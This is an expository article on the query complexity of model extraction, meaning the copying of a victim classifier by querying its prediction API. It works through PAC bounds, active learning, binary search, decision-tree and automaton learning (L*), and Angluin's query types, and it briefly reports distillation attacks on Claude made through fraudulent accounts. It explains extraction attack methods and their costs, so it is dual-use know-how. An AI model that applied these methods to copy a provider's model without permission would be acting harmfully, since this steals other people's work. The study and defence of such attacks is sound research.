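# Query complexity of model extraction and its relation to active learning

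## Stealing a model through its answers, and counting the queries

In model extraction, an attacker who cannot see inside a machine-learning model copies it by sending it inputs and reading its answers. The original is called the victim model, and the copy trained on its answers is the substitute model. Some papers call the victim a target model, and the substitute a knockoff, surrogate or student. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists these synonyms in a table. Each input the attacker sends is a query, and the number of queries needed for a good copy is the query complexity of the attack. Learning theorists have studied nearly the same number since the 1980s, asking how many values of an unknown function a learner must see before it can predict the rest.

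In the usual setting, a company keeps a trained model on its own servers and sells access through an interface that takes an input and returns a prediction. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run such prediction services, typically charging per query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes these services as hiding the model's architecture and parameters from customers. A lender, for example, might send an applicant's age, income and debts and get back "good risk" or "bad risk".

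An attack on such a service is a loop. The attacker picks an input, sends it, records the answer, and fits the substitute model to all the input-answer pairs collected so far. The attacker may pick the next input at random or use the current substitute model to choose it, for instance by picking an input where that model's prediction is least certain. The loop stops when the budget runs out or the copy is good enough.

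The number of queries needed to extract a model depends heavily on what the service returns. Some services add a confidence value to the predicted class, such as "bad risk, 0.8312". *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how much this reveals about a logistic regression model, which computes its confidence by a fixed formula from a weighted sum of the d input features plus a constant. Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitably chosen queries recover the model. Across the paper's two-class data sets, this took 41 queries on average. Most of the theory concerns services that return only the predicted class, called a hard label. In that setting, an attack that located the boundary between the classes by searching along each feature needed about 2,050 queries.

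### What a query costs

The simplest reason to count queries is that they cost money. In 2016 Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and BigML, a smaller platform, charged between $0.10 and $5. Tramèr and colleagues copied a decision tree for credit risks on BigML with 1,150 queries, so a customer who expected to need more predictions than that would save money by copying the tree first and using the copy for free. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) put the cost of extracting most linear classifiers on Amazon at $0.09, or about 900 queries at $0.0001 each. An expensive training run doesn't protect the owner of a logistic regression, since d + 1 queries are enough to extract it however many records the owner trained it on.

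Queries also take time. In the 2016 experiments, Amazon's service took about 100 milliseconds per answer and BigML's about 500. One attack with 4,013 queries ran for 2,088 seconds, most of it spent waiting. A million queries sent one after another at Amazon's speed would take 28 hours, and a provider that caps the rate of requests can make this take much longer. An attacker who fixes all the inputs in advance can send them as a batch instead of waiting for each answer to choose the next input.

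Each query also exposes the attacker, because it passes through the provider's systems, where monitoring may pick out a suspicious customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic attributed them to three Chinese laboratories that were training their own models on Claude's output. In October of the same year, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the harvested data by around 90 to 99%.

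### When a copy counts as good

Write f for the victim model and g for the substitute model, each of which maps an input x to a class. If D is the distribution from which inputs come, the error of the substitute model is

err(g) = Pr[ g(x) ≠ f(x) ], with x drawn from D,

the chance that the two models give different classes for a random input. Agreement is 1 − err(g), which experimenters estimate as the share of test inputs on which the two predictions coincide.

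Agreement is easy to confuse with task accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model predicts the *true* class. Tramèr and colleagues note that a substitute model may predict the truth better than the victim model does and still be a poor copy. If the victim is right on 90% of inputs and the substitute agrees with it on 95%, the substitute's accuracy is between 85% and 95%. But two models that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20%. An attacker who wants a free product can accept that much disagreement, while one who wants to study the copy to get spam past the original probably can't.

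The measured agreement between the copy and the original also depends on the choice of D. Tramèr and colleagues tested copies on held-out data, which resemble the training data, and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. For a small neural network trained on census records, 1,112 queries that returned confidence values gave 98.17% agreement on the held-out data but only 94.32% on the uniform inputs. Real inputs tend to lie away from the boundaries between classes, where even a rough copy usually agrees with the original.

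The theory assumes that the victim model f belongs to a known hypothesis class, such as all linear classifiers or all decision trees of a certain size. Without this assumption, f could be any function, and its answers on a thousand inputs would imply nothing about its answer on a new one.

The standard definition of successful learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, learning. It has two dials. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest error that the learner will put up with, and the failure probability δ is the chance of missing even that target, which can happen because a random sample may be an unlucky one. A learner succeeds if

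Pr[ err(g) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

for every f in the hypothesis class and every distribution D. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 runs in 100 must end in a copy that differs from the victim model on no more than one input in a thousand. The smallest number of random labelled examples that makes this possible is the sample complexity, M(ε, δ).

How large M is depends on how flexible the class is, and for classifiers with two labels the right measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of assigning the two labels to those points, some function in the class produces exactly that assignment. The VC dimension, here also written d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter three points that form a triangle but no set of four, so their VC dimension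 is 3. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled how the pieces fit together:

M(ε, δ) = Θ( (d + log(1/δ)) / ε ),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Lower bounds of this form dated from 1989, but the upper bounds had carried an extra logarithmic factor until Hanneke removed it, with an algorithm that takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. Halving the error doubles the number of labels, while a smaller δ costs little. The formula covers the worst distribution, so an attacker who faces a kinder one may need less.

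It also covers only the *realizable* case, in which f belongs to the class. In the *agnostic* case, the labels may follow no function in the class, and the learner aims only to come within ε of the best function in it. The classical bound then rises to order d/ε², which at ε = 0.001 is a thousand times d/ε. An attacker who guesses the wrong type of model faces an intermediate case, because the victim model still returns one fixed answer per input but no function in the attacker's class reproduces all of them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies fixed labels of this kind in ordinary learning, but the mathematics also applies to extraction. The number of labels needed is of order 1/ε for some classes, apart from logarithmic factors, and of order 1/ε² for others.

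### Four ways of getting labels

Everything so far describes passive learning, in which the learner receives random examples. In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) distinguishes three versions.

In stream-based sampling, unlabelled inputs arrive one at a time from D, and the learner either requests the label or lets the input go. A sensible rule is to request the label only if two functions in the class fit all the answers so far but disagree about this input. Otherwise, the learner can already work out the label. Pool-based active learning starts from a large fixed collection of unlabelled inputs, which the learner can rank before picking the most useful one. Most applied work is pool-based because unlabelled text and images are easy to gather in bulk. In query synthesis, the learner makes up its own inputs,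 including ones that D would never produce.

Query synthesis has a poor reputation when people do the labelling. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which a learner generated images of handwritten characters for human annotators, and many were unrecognizable hybrids. This problem doesn't arise when a machine answers the queries. In another of Settles's examples, a laboratory robot designed and ran its own experiments on yeast at a hundredth of the cost of random ones. A prediction service will also label an image of static as readily as a photograph, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat query synthesis as the natural description of an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's data.

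### A threshold on a line

The simplest example of how choosing queries can reduce the number needed is a victim model with a single secret threshold θ. Its inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and it returns 1 if the input x is above θ and 0 otherwise. The class of all such thresholds has VC dimension 1, because for any two points, no threshold labels the left one 1 and the right one 0.

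A passive learner collects n random labelled inputs and can put its own threshold at the smallest input with label 1. The copy is wrong only on inputs between θ and that point. Its error exceeds ε only if none of the n inputs fell in the stretch of length ε just above θ, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, the chance of failure after 1/ε = 1,000 random labels can still be 0.999^1000, about 37%, and reducing it to 5% takes 2,995 labels. A cleverer rule would hardly help if it had to work for every distribution, because a lower bound that Hanneke quotes, ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ), gives 2,993 labels when the allowed chance of failure δ is 5%.

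A learner that chooses its inputs can use binary search. Suppose θ = 0.3. The query 0.5 returns 1, so θ is below 0.5. The query 0.25 returns 0, so θ is at least 0.25. Then 0.375 and 0.3125 both return 1, so after four queries θ lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each answer halves the interval, so ten queries (log2(1/0.001) is 9.97) leave an interval of width 1/1024, and any guess inside it has an error below 0.001. The search involves no randomness, so δ is zero. For an error of one in a million, the search needs 20 queries, while the passive learner needs about three million labels.

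Pool-based learning gets almost the same saving without inventing any inputs. The learner draws 2,995 unlabelled numbers, sorts them, and runs the binary search over the sorted list. It still needs as many inputs as before, but it requests only twelve labels, which determine all the others. The number of labels a learner requests is its label complexity.

Settles calls this a toy task, and it is a very easy one because the victim model always answers correctly and there is only one dimension. A single wrong answer would permanently send the plain search into the wrong half. For linear classifiers in several dimensions, the reduction in queries depends on the distribution and disappears in the worst case.

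### From spam filters to prediction services

An early attack on real classifiers already used searches of this kind. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who has one message that a linear filter blocks and one that it lets through. If the spammer changes the first into the second feature by feature, the verdict must flip at some point. From there, if the features are continuous, a line search along each one yields its weight relative to the others, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially. Lowd and Meek wanted to find the smallest change that gets a message through, rather than to copy the filter, so they distinguished their problem from both PAC learning and active learning. Tramèr and colleagues did aim to copy the model. They attacked models on Amazon and BigML that they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for victims, and with 650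 to 4,013 queries they obtained copies that matched on every input tested. They also noted that when a service returns only hard labels, the attacker faces a problem already studied in learning theory, and they took one of their hard-label attacks from active learning. Most of the more than 100 papers on attacks and defences that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed appeared from 2016 onwards. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later generalized the connection to active learning, stating that any active learner that synthesizes its queries is already an extraction attack with the same number of queries.

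## Why extraction is a form of active learning

To treat attackers as learners, Chandrasekaran and colleagues first define an attack by means of an experiment. The experiment fixes a hypothesis class F, an error measure Err, a target error ε and a query budget q. A server holds the victim model f, which is one of the functions in F. The experiment then has two steps:

1. The attacker receives a description of F and sends the server at most q inputs, choosing each one in the light of the answers so far. For each input x the server returns f(x) and nothing else.
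2. The attacker outputs a substitute model g. The result is 1 if Err(g) ≤ ε and 0 otherwise.

An attacker implements an *ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ* if

Pr[ result = 1 ] ≥ γ for every f in F.

The only randomness in this definition comes from the attacker, so a method that copies 99% of the functions in F perfectly but always fails on the rest doesn't qualify, even though it might satisfy an attacker in practice. The definition doesn't specify Err, which can be the probability that the two models disagree on a random input or the distance between their parameters.

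### Turning a learner into an attacker, and back

A learner that synthesizes its queries has a rule for constructing the next input and a rule for stopping. Its query complexity is q(ε, δ) if, for every f in F, that many answers give it a g with Err(g) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that any such learner yields an ε-extraction attack of complexity q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ. The proof takes one step. The attacker runs the learner, forwards each of its queries to the server, and passes back the answers. These are the same answers that the learner would have received in its own setting, so

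Pr[ result = 1 ] = Pr[ the learner outputs g with Err(g) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

A pool-based learner would also need a supply of inputs from the distribution D, which the attacker may not have.

Conversely, any extraction attack that works from hard labels becomes a membership-query learner if a membership oracle answers its queries in place of the server. The learner uses the same number of queries and has δ = 1 − γ. So if no learner can succeed with fewer than q queries, no such attack can either. Chandrasekaran and colleagues state only the direction from learner to attacker as a formal observation, but they later call the two problems equivalent.

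A query bound from active learning applies to extraction only under the same error measure. Suppose, for example, that F contains 10,000 functions, each of which returns 1 for a single four-digit code and 0 for all the others. A learner that must always identify the function exactly needs 9,999 queries in the worst case, and so does an attacker with the same goal. But if Err is the chance of disagreement on a random code and ε is 0.001, a copy that always returns 0 succeeds without any queries, because it is wrong on only one code in 10,000.

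Before the attacks on prediction services, researchers had already used trained models as oracles to make copies that served the models' owners. Settles describes a 1996 method that queried a neural network to build a decision tree that people could read, and a 2006 method that compressed large collections of models into small networks. He classes both as active learning with a model in place of the human annotator.

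### Linear regression

A linear regression model returns a number instead of a class:

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d.

As with the confidence values of logistic regression, d + 1 affinely independent queries reveal all the coefficients. The easiest choice is the zero vector and the d vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With two features, if the input (0, 0) returns 20, (1, 0) returns 23 and (0, 1) returns 15, then the coefficients are 20, 3 and −5. By the definition, this is a 0-extraction attack of complexity d + 1 and confidence 1.

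No attack can guarantee an exact copy with fewer than d + 1 queries, because d equations in d + 1 unknowns leave infinitely many solutions. The upper and lower bounds therefore match, which rarely happens with classifiers. The attacker can also fix every input in advance, so choosing queries adaptively doesn't help here.

### Boolean decision trees

Suppose the victim model is a decision tree with m leaves that takes n-bit strings as input. Each internal node tests one bit, and each leaf returns +1 or −1. In 1993, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published an algorithm that learns such trees from membership queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give it as an example of an existing algorithm that can be used as an extraction attack. The number of queries it makes is polynomial in n, m and 1/ε.

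The algorithm describes the tree by its correlations with parity functions. For a set S of bit positions, the parity function χ_S(x) is +1 if x has an even number of 1s in those positions and −1 if it has an odd number. Any function f with values ±1 is a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ parity functions. The weight of χ_S, written f̂(S), is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. Take a lender's tree that refuses a loan (−1) only if bits 1 and 2 are both 1. This tree is

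f = ½ + ½χ_{1} + ½χ_{2} − ½χ_{1,2},

and it has just these four nonzero weights even if the application form has 100 bits.

Small trees always have this concentrated form. The conditions that lead to one leaf form a logical AND, and the absolute weights of an AND add up to 1. The absolute weights of a tree with m leaves therefore add up to at most m, so at most m/τ of them can be as large as τ. Trevisan and Etesami (2005), in *Notes for Lecture 9*, give a compact proof that the large weights are enough:

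1. Find every set S with |f̂(S)| ≥ τ, where τ = ε/2m.
2. Estimate each of these weights from the answers to random queries.
3. Output the sign of the estimated weighted sum.

The weights that the algorithm leaves out contribute at most τm = ε/2 to the error, and sufficiently accurate estimates keep the rest of the error below ε/2.

Finding the large weights among 2ⁿ candidates is the step that requires chosen inputs. The algorithm groups the sets S by which of the first k positions they contain and estimates the total squared weight of each group. It drops the groups whose total is too small, splits the others by position k + 1, and repeats. The estimates require pairs of queries that agree on the last n − k bits and differ at random on the first k, and random examples would almost never contain such a pair. Bshouty and Feldman (2002), in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership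 Queries*, tried to weaken the requirement because membership queries are "often unavailable in learning applications", but a prediction service makes them available to any customer.

The resulting attack is fast to compute but needs many queries. For n = 100 bits, m = 20 leaves and ε = δ = 0.05, τ is 0.00125 and up to 16,000 weights can be that large. Standard bounds for averages then require roughly 17 million queries for the estimates alone. A counting argument for finite classes shows that about 2,600 labels on random inputs are enough to learn the same trees, provided the learner can find a 20-leaf tree that fits them all. Finding that tree is the hard part, and the method in *Learning decision trees from random examples* takes n^O(log n) time for trees of polynomial size. In this case, membership queries save computing time rather than labels.

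A polynomial query bound can also have a high exponent. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) reports that the deterministic version of the Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm needs 2^(18d+o(d)) · log n queries for trees of depth d. A tree of depth d has up to 2^d leaves, so this is about the 18th power of the number of leaves. At depth 5 the leading factor is 2⁹⁰, so if the input has fewer than 90 bits, an attacker would need fewer queries to try every possible input. A later randomized algorithm by Vitaly Feldman needs about the square of the number of leaves, apart from logarithmic factors, and Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon improve on both.

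### Inputs that mean nothing

The experiment assumes an oracle that answers every query correctly. People often can't do this, as the history of one algorithm for learning neural networks shows. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, tested it on randomly generated networks. Ordinary training on random examples did badly on the larger ones. With 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, 150 hours of computing produced networks that fitted only 90% of the training data. The algorithm avoided this difficulty by using queries. It was guaranteed to learn networks of up to four hidden units in polynomial time, and in the tests it learned far more complicated ones.

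In 1992, Lang and Baum then tried the algorithm on handwritten digits, with people as the oracle. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, report that a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7", and that people labelled such blurs very inconsistently. The queries lay near the boundary between two classes because answers are most informative there, but human annotators, unlike a network, have no exact boundary.

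Active learning results that account for the limitations of human annotators therefore overstate how many queries extraction needs. For instance, *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* counts extra queries for annotators who abstain on difficult queries until they have seen enough to decide. An attacker on a prediction service does not need these extra queries.

Some services do reject inputs that look wrong, which reintroduces abstentions. Angluin and colleagues model an oracle that answers "I don't know" on a fixed set of inputs picked by an adversary, so repeating a query doesn't help. Their algorithms may take longer as this set grows. For one class they construct, the number of queries is exponential in the size of the set. An upper bound from the standard theory can therefore be far too low for a service that refuses queries, but a lower bound remains valid as long as the refusals reveal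 nothing about f.

### A victim from an unknown class

In step 1 of the experiment, the attacker receives a description of F. Real providers often keep the type of model secret, so the attacker has to guess. A wrong guess can harm an active learner more than a passive one, because the guess also determines which inputs the active learner never queries.

Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker assumes that the victim model's output switches from 0 to 1 at a single threshold. The output does switch at 0.3, but the model also returns 0 for inputs between 0.8 and 0.9. The binary search starts at 0.5 and then stays below it, closing in on 0.3. After ten queries, all the answers fit a single threshold, but the copy is wrong on 10% of uniformly distributed inputs. Continuing the search wouldn't reveal the mistake, whereas fifty uniformly random queries would include at least one between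 0.8 and 0.9 with a probability of 99.5%.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also point out that labels chosen for learning one class of model form a biased sample and may work poorly for training another. An attacker who guesses the wrong class and finds out late may have to buy new labels. They suggest that a provider could exploit this by answering with a model from a different class than the attacker expects, though they leave open how well query synthesis would work against this defense.

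An upper bound for F is not guaranteed to hold when the victim model f lies outside F, and the bounds for learning with the wrong class are higher. A lower bound for F also holds for any larger class containing F, because an attack that works for every function in the larger class also works for every function in F. An attacker who knows less about the victim model therefore never needs fewer queries in the worst case.

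### Answers that contain more than a label

When a service returns more than a class, the attacker can ignore the additional information, so every hard-label attack still works and every upper bound still holds. The lower bounds no longer apply, because the proof of the converse assumed that a membership oracle could give the same answers as the server.

In 2019, according to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Google and Microsoft returned confidence scores for neural networks and, for decision trees, the identity of the leaf that an input reached. Tramèr and colleagues had used leaf identities and answers to incomplete inputs to trace a tree path by path. Their attack took 18,323 queries on a tree trained on census records. An active learner that received only labels used 244,188 queries, about 13 times as many, and its copy was 80.2% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the victim model.

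The label-only attack used fewer queries (1,334 versus 5,205) on a tree trained on a survey about steak. But its copy was right on 73.1% of test inputs and the victim model on 52.1%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of them, which makes the copy a poor extraction by the definition.

### Error on real inputs

A learner that invents its own inputs gets no information about which inputs occur in practice, so its guarantee concerns something other than the error on real data. For Boolean trees this is the *uniform error*, the chance of disagreement on a random bit string. For halfspaces it is usually the *geometric error*, the distance between the normal vectors of the two separating hyperplanes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concede that the geometric error often has no direct relation to the error on real data. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, prefers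 pools partly because invented queries may have limited value for generalization. This problem remains when a machine answers the queries.

Eisenberg (1992) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Pac-learning using Random and Chosen Examples* that when D is unknown and can be any distribution, a learner that can construct inputs still needs as many examples as a passive learner, up to a constant factor, for a fixed class such as thresholds or halfspaces. In such a class, any f has a neighbour f′ so similar that the learner's inputs will almost certainly fail to separate the two. An adversary picks an input w on which they differ and gives it probability ε under D. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, a learner that sees m examples never draws w. It then cannot tell f from f′, and whatever label it gives to w is wrong for one of them. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it must see on the order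 of (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) examples, drawn or constructed.

The ten-query binary search avoided this bound only because its inputs were uniformly distributed. If all real inputs fell inside the narrow interval that the search leaves unresolved, the copy could be wrong on every one of them. The pool-based search requested only twelve labels, but it drew 2,995 inputs from D, and Eisenberg's bound applies to the total number of examples the learner sees.

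A guarantee on error under the uniform distribution carries over to D if D is not too concentrated. Suppose no region has more than s times the probability under D that it has under the uniform distribution. A copy with uniform error ε/s then has error at most ε on real inputs. If a learner's query count grows with log(1/ε), as in binary search, reaching this smaller error takes about log₂ s additional queries, or ten for s = 1,000. If the count grows with 1/ε², it increases by a factor of s², here a million. Some tree learners also work for distributions other than the uniform one. *Simple learning algorithms for decision trees and multivariate polynomials* covers product distributions, in which the features are independent, provided that none of them is nearly constant. Real inputs often don't meet this condition, since features such as a loan applicant's income and debts are usually related.

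Even when D is known, an informative query may not reduce prediction error. In *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues consider a victim model with two thresholds, where half of the inputs test each one. A learner that bisects only the range of one threshold gains a full bit of information with every query, the most that a two-valued answer can contain. Yet if it guesses the other threshold at random, its expected error never falls below 1/6.

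The uniform distribution is a very bad substitute for D when the inputs are images or text. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, estimate that the probability of a random input resembling the victim's data is 0.00001% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.01% for MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. A copy that is wrong on one in a million uniformly random inputs could therefore be wrong on every photograph.

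The mismatch can also make a bound too pessimistic. Shafran and colleagues describe a classifier whose boundary is a single straight line where real inputs lie but has four more straight pieces outside that region. An attacker who doesn't know where the real inputs lie has to fit nine parameters, which takes at least ten queries, while one who does know can ignore the extra pieces and needs two queries.

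An attacker with no real data can still avoid the problem by identifying f exactly, if the class is finite. If the inputs between 0 and 1 have six decimal places, there are about a million distinguishable thresholds, and 20 queries are enough to identify the right one. The copy then makes no errors under any distribution.

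## Exact learning with membership and equivalence queries

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a setting in which the learner knows the hypothesis class and must eventually stop and output a function that equals the victim model f on every input. The learner can make six kinds of query. In five of them, it supplies a whole function g instead of a single input.

| Query | The learner supplies | "Yes" means | A "no" comes with |
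|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | an input x | f(x) = 1 | nothing more |
| Equivalence | a function g | g and f agree on every input | an input on which they differ |
| Subset | a function g | f is 1 wherever g is 1 | an input with g = 1 and f = 0 |
| Superset | a function g | g is 1 wherever f is 1 | an input with f = 1 and g = 0 |
| Disjointness | a function g | f and g are never both 1 | an input on which both are 1 |
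| Exhaustiveness | a function g | f and g are never both 0 | an input on which both are 0 |

The input that comes with a "no" is a counterexample. In one of Angluin's examples, a learner has to work out which of two poker hands wins. It might conjecture that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The reply to this equivalence query could be "no", with a counterexample in which the first hand has a pair of twos and the second has a pair of jacks. The learner does not choose the counterexample, so a method counts as correct only if it works for every possible one.

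A prediction service answers only membership queries, but an attacker can still use equivalence queries by imitating them with random inputs.

### Halving the class

If the class contains N functions, a learner with only equivalence queries could propose them one by one, which takes up to N − 1 queries. If the target is one of the 10,000 four-digit codes, for example, each "no" may rule out only the proposed code.

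The halving algorithm does much better by proposing a function that need not belong to the class. It keeps a list of the functions that fit all the counterexamples so far. Its conjecture g gives each input the answer that most functions on the list give, with ties going to 0. If a counterexample x shows that g(x) is wrong, then at least half of the list was wrong about x too, and the algorithm deletes those functions. After j counterexamples, at most N/2^j functions remain. The victim model is always among them, so

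1 ≤ N/2^j, and therefore j ≤ log₂ N.

When only one function is left, the algorithm outputs it without another query, so log₂ N equivalence queries (rounded down) are always enough. For the four-digit codes this gives 13, but one query is enough. The majority answer is 0 for every code, so the algorithm first proposes "always 0", and the only possible counterexample is the secret code itself.

The halving algorithm is often impractical because it has to list every remaining candidate. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) quotes an upper bound of n^(2n) · 2ⁿ · n/n! on the number of finite automata with n states and a two-letter alphabet. For n = 20 this is about 2^136, so the algorithm would need at most 136 equivalence queries, but no computer could store the list or take the majority vote. For some classes, such as ANDs of short clauses, Angluin shows how to find the majority answer without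 a list. For most classes, nobody knows how to do this.

Membership queries can greatly reduce the number of equivalence queries a learner needs. Suppose a lender's model looks at n yes/no features and approves a loan if the applicant has every feature in at least one of m combinations, such as "homeowner and employed" or "guarantor and no debts". The learner begins by conjecturing that the model approves nobody. A counterexample is then an applicant whom the model approves and the conjecture rejects. The learner removes this applicant's features one at a time, using a membership query after each removal to check whether the model still approves, and puts back any feature that is needed. The remaining features form one of the m combinations. The learner adds it to the conjecture and makes the next equivalence query. Angluin proves that this takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership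 queries. With 20 features and five combinations, the limits are six equivalence queries and 100 membership queries. If the equivalence queries returned only "yes" or "no", without counterexamples, the number of queries needed in the worst case would be exponential in the number of features.

### How L* learns an automaton

The best-known algorithm of this type is L*, which Angluin had published a year earlier, in 1987. It learns finite automata. An automaton reads a string one letter at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It returns 1 if it ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

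L* relies on the fact that, in the smallest automaton for any such function, two strings lead to the same state exactly when no suffix appended to both makes their answers differ. It therefore keeps an observation table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, and each entry records the victim model's answer to the combined string. The upper rows hold the prefixes that represent states. The lower rows hold every one-letter extension of those prefixes, and L* reads the transitions between states from them.

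1. Start with the empty string as the only upper row and the only column. Fill every empty cell, now and later, with a membership query.
2. Check that the table is *closed*, meaning that every lower row has the same entries as some upper row. If one doesn't, it leads to a state that the upper part lacks. Move it up, and add its one-letter extensions below.
3. Check that the table is *consistent*, meaning that two upper rows with the same entries still match each other after the same letter is attached to both. If attaching the letter x produces a difference in column e, the two beginnings lead to different states after all. Add the column xe, which separates them.
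4. Once the table is closed and consistent, build a conjecture. It has one state for each distinct row of entries in the upper part, and the lower part supplies the moves. A state accepts if its entry in the first column is 1.
5. Ask an equivalence query. If the answer is a counterexample, add it and all its beginnings to the upper part and return to step 2.

### A run with three states

Suppose the victim model takes strings of the letters *a* and *b* and returns 1 if the number of *a*'s is divisible by 3. It needs three states to track the number of *a*'s modulo 3.

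At first the upper part contains only the empty string, with the entry 1. Below it, *a* has the entry 0 and *b* has 1. No upper row has a 0, so the table is not closed. L* moves *a* up and adds *aa* and *ab*:

| Part | Beginning | Ending: empty |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty | 1 |
| Upper | *a* | 0 |
| Lower | *b* | 1 |
| Lower | *aa* | 0 |
| Lower | *ab* | 0 |

This table is closed and consistent after five membership queries. The conjecture has two states, and once it has read an *a*, it returns 0 forever. Suppose the equivalence query returns the counterexample *aaa*, whose correct answer is 1. L* adds *aa* and *aaa* to the upper part of the table, and filling the enlarged table takes four more queries (*aaa*, *aab*, *aaaa* and *aaab*).

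Now the rows for *a* and *aa* both contain 0, but attaching another *a* gives *aa* with a 0 and *aaa* with a 1. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds a column for the ending *a*. Four of its nine cells repeat strings that the victim model has already answered, and the other five need new queries:

| Part | Beginning | Ending: empty | Ending: *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty | 1 | 0 |
| Upper | *a* | 0 | 0 |
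| Upper | *aa* | 0 | 1 |
| Upper | *aaa* | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | *b* | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | *ab* | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | *aab* | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | *aaaa* | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | *aaab* | 1 | 0 |

The upper part has three distinct rows: (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). Each *a* moves the automaton to the state for the next row and each *b* leaves it in the same state, so the second conjecture is correct. The whole run took 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries. Yamamoto's *Learning Automata with Queries* works through another three-state automaton, which takes 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

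### How the count grows

Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton for f. Each conjecture L* makes is the only automaton of its size or smaller that fits the table. A counterexample rules it out, so the next conjecture must have at least one more state. No conjecture has more than n states, because rows with different entries correspond to different states of the smallest automaton for f. L* therefore makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures and needs at most n equivalence queries.

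The membership queries fill the table, so its size limits their number. Counterexamples add at most m(n − 1) rows to the upper part, and other steps account for at most n. The lower part is at most k times as large, and there are at most n columns, so L* needs no more than

(k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n

membership queries, which is of order kmn². For the run above the formula gives 81, compared with the 14 actually used.

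The length m can dominate this count, and the learner doesn't control it. With 100 states, two letters and a counterexample of 1,000 letters, the formula allows almost 30 million queries. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a way to use a long counterexample without putting all its prefixes into the table. Their method replaces the first i letters of the counterexample with the upper row's string that leads the conjecture to the same state, then queries the victim model on the result. With i = 0, the query is the counterexample itself. With i = m, only the upper row's string is left, and the victim model's answer matches the conjecture's answer to the counterexample. The victim model's answers in these two cases differ, so its answer must change at some step as i increases from 0 to m. The letters after that point form a new column that separates two states. A binary search finds the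 point in about log₂ m queries.

According to the survey *Model Learning* (2019), algorithms that search in this way need on the order of kn² + n log m membership queries, or about 21,000 in the example. A newer algorithm, L#, uses a similar search and is described in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021). *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) proves a query bound for L# in the proof assistant Agda.

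### Random tests in place of equivalence queries

A prediction service can't confirm that a copy is correct, because it only evaluates inputs. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) considers a similar limitation in a program's input parser, which an outsider can learn about only by running it on strings. Angluin worried that human experts can classify a case but may not be able to judge a complete theory. The learner can instead test each conjecture on random inputs from a distribution D. If the victim model disagrees with the conjecture on a sampled input, that input is the counterexample. If they agree on every sampled input, the learner accepts the conjecture and stops.

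The number of tests has to rise slowly from one conjecture to the next, because every test is another opportunity to accept a bad copy by luck. For the i-th conjecture, Angluin uses

q_i = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random inputs, rounded up. Suppose the i-th conjecture has an error of more than ε under D. A single random input fails to expose it with probability less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it passes every test is at most

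(1 − ε)^(q_i) ≤ e^(−ε q_i) ≤ δ/2^i.

The probability of ever accepting a bad conjecture is then at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. So any algorithm that identifies f exactly with equivalence queries becomes a PAC learner when random tests replace those queries. The bound on the number of conjectures still holds, because every counterexample a test finds is a real one.

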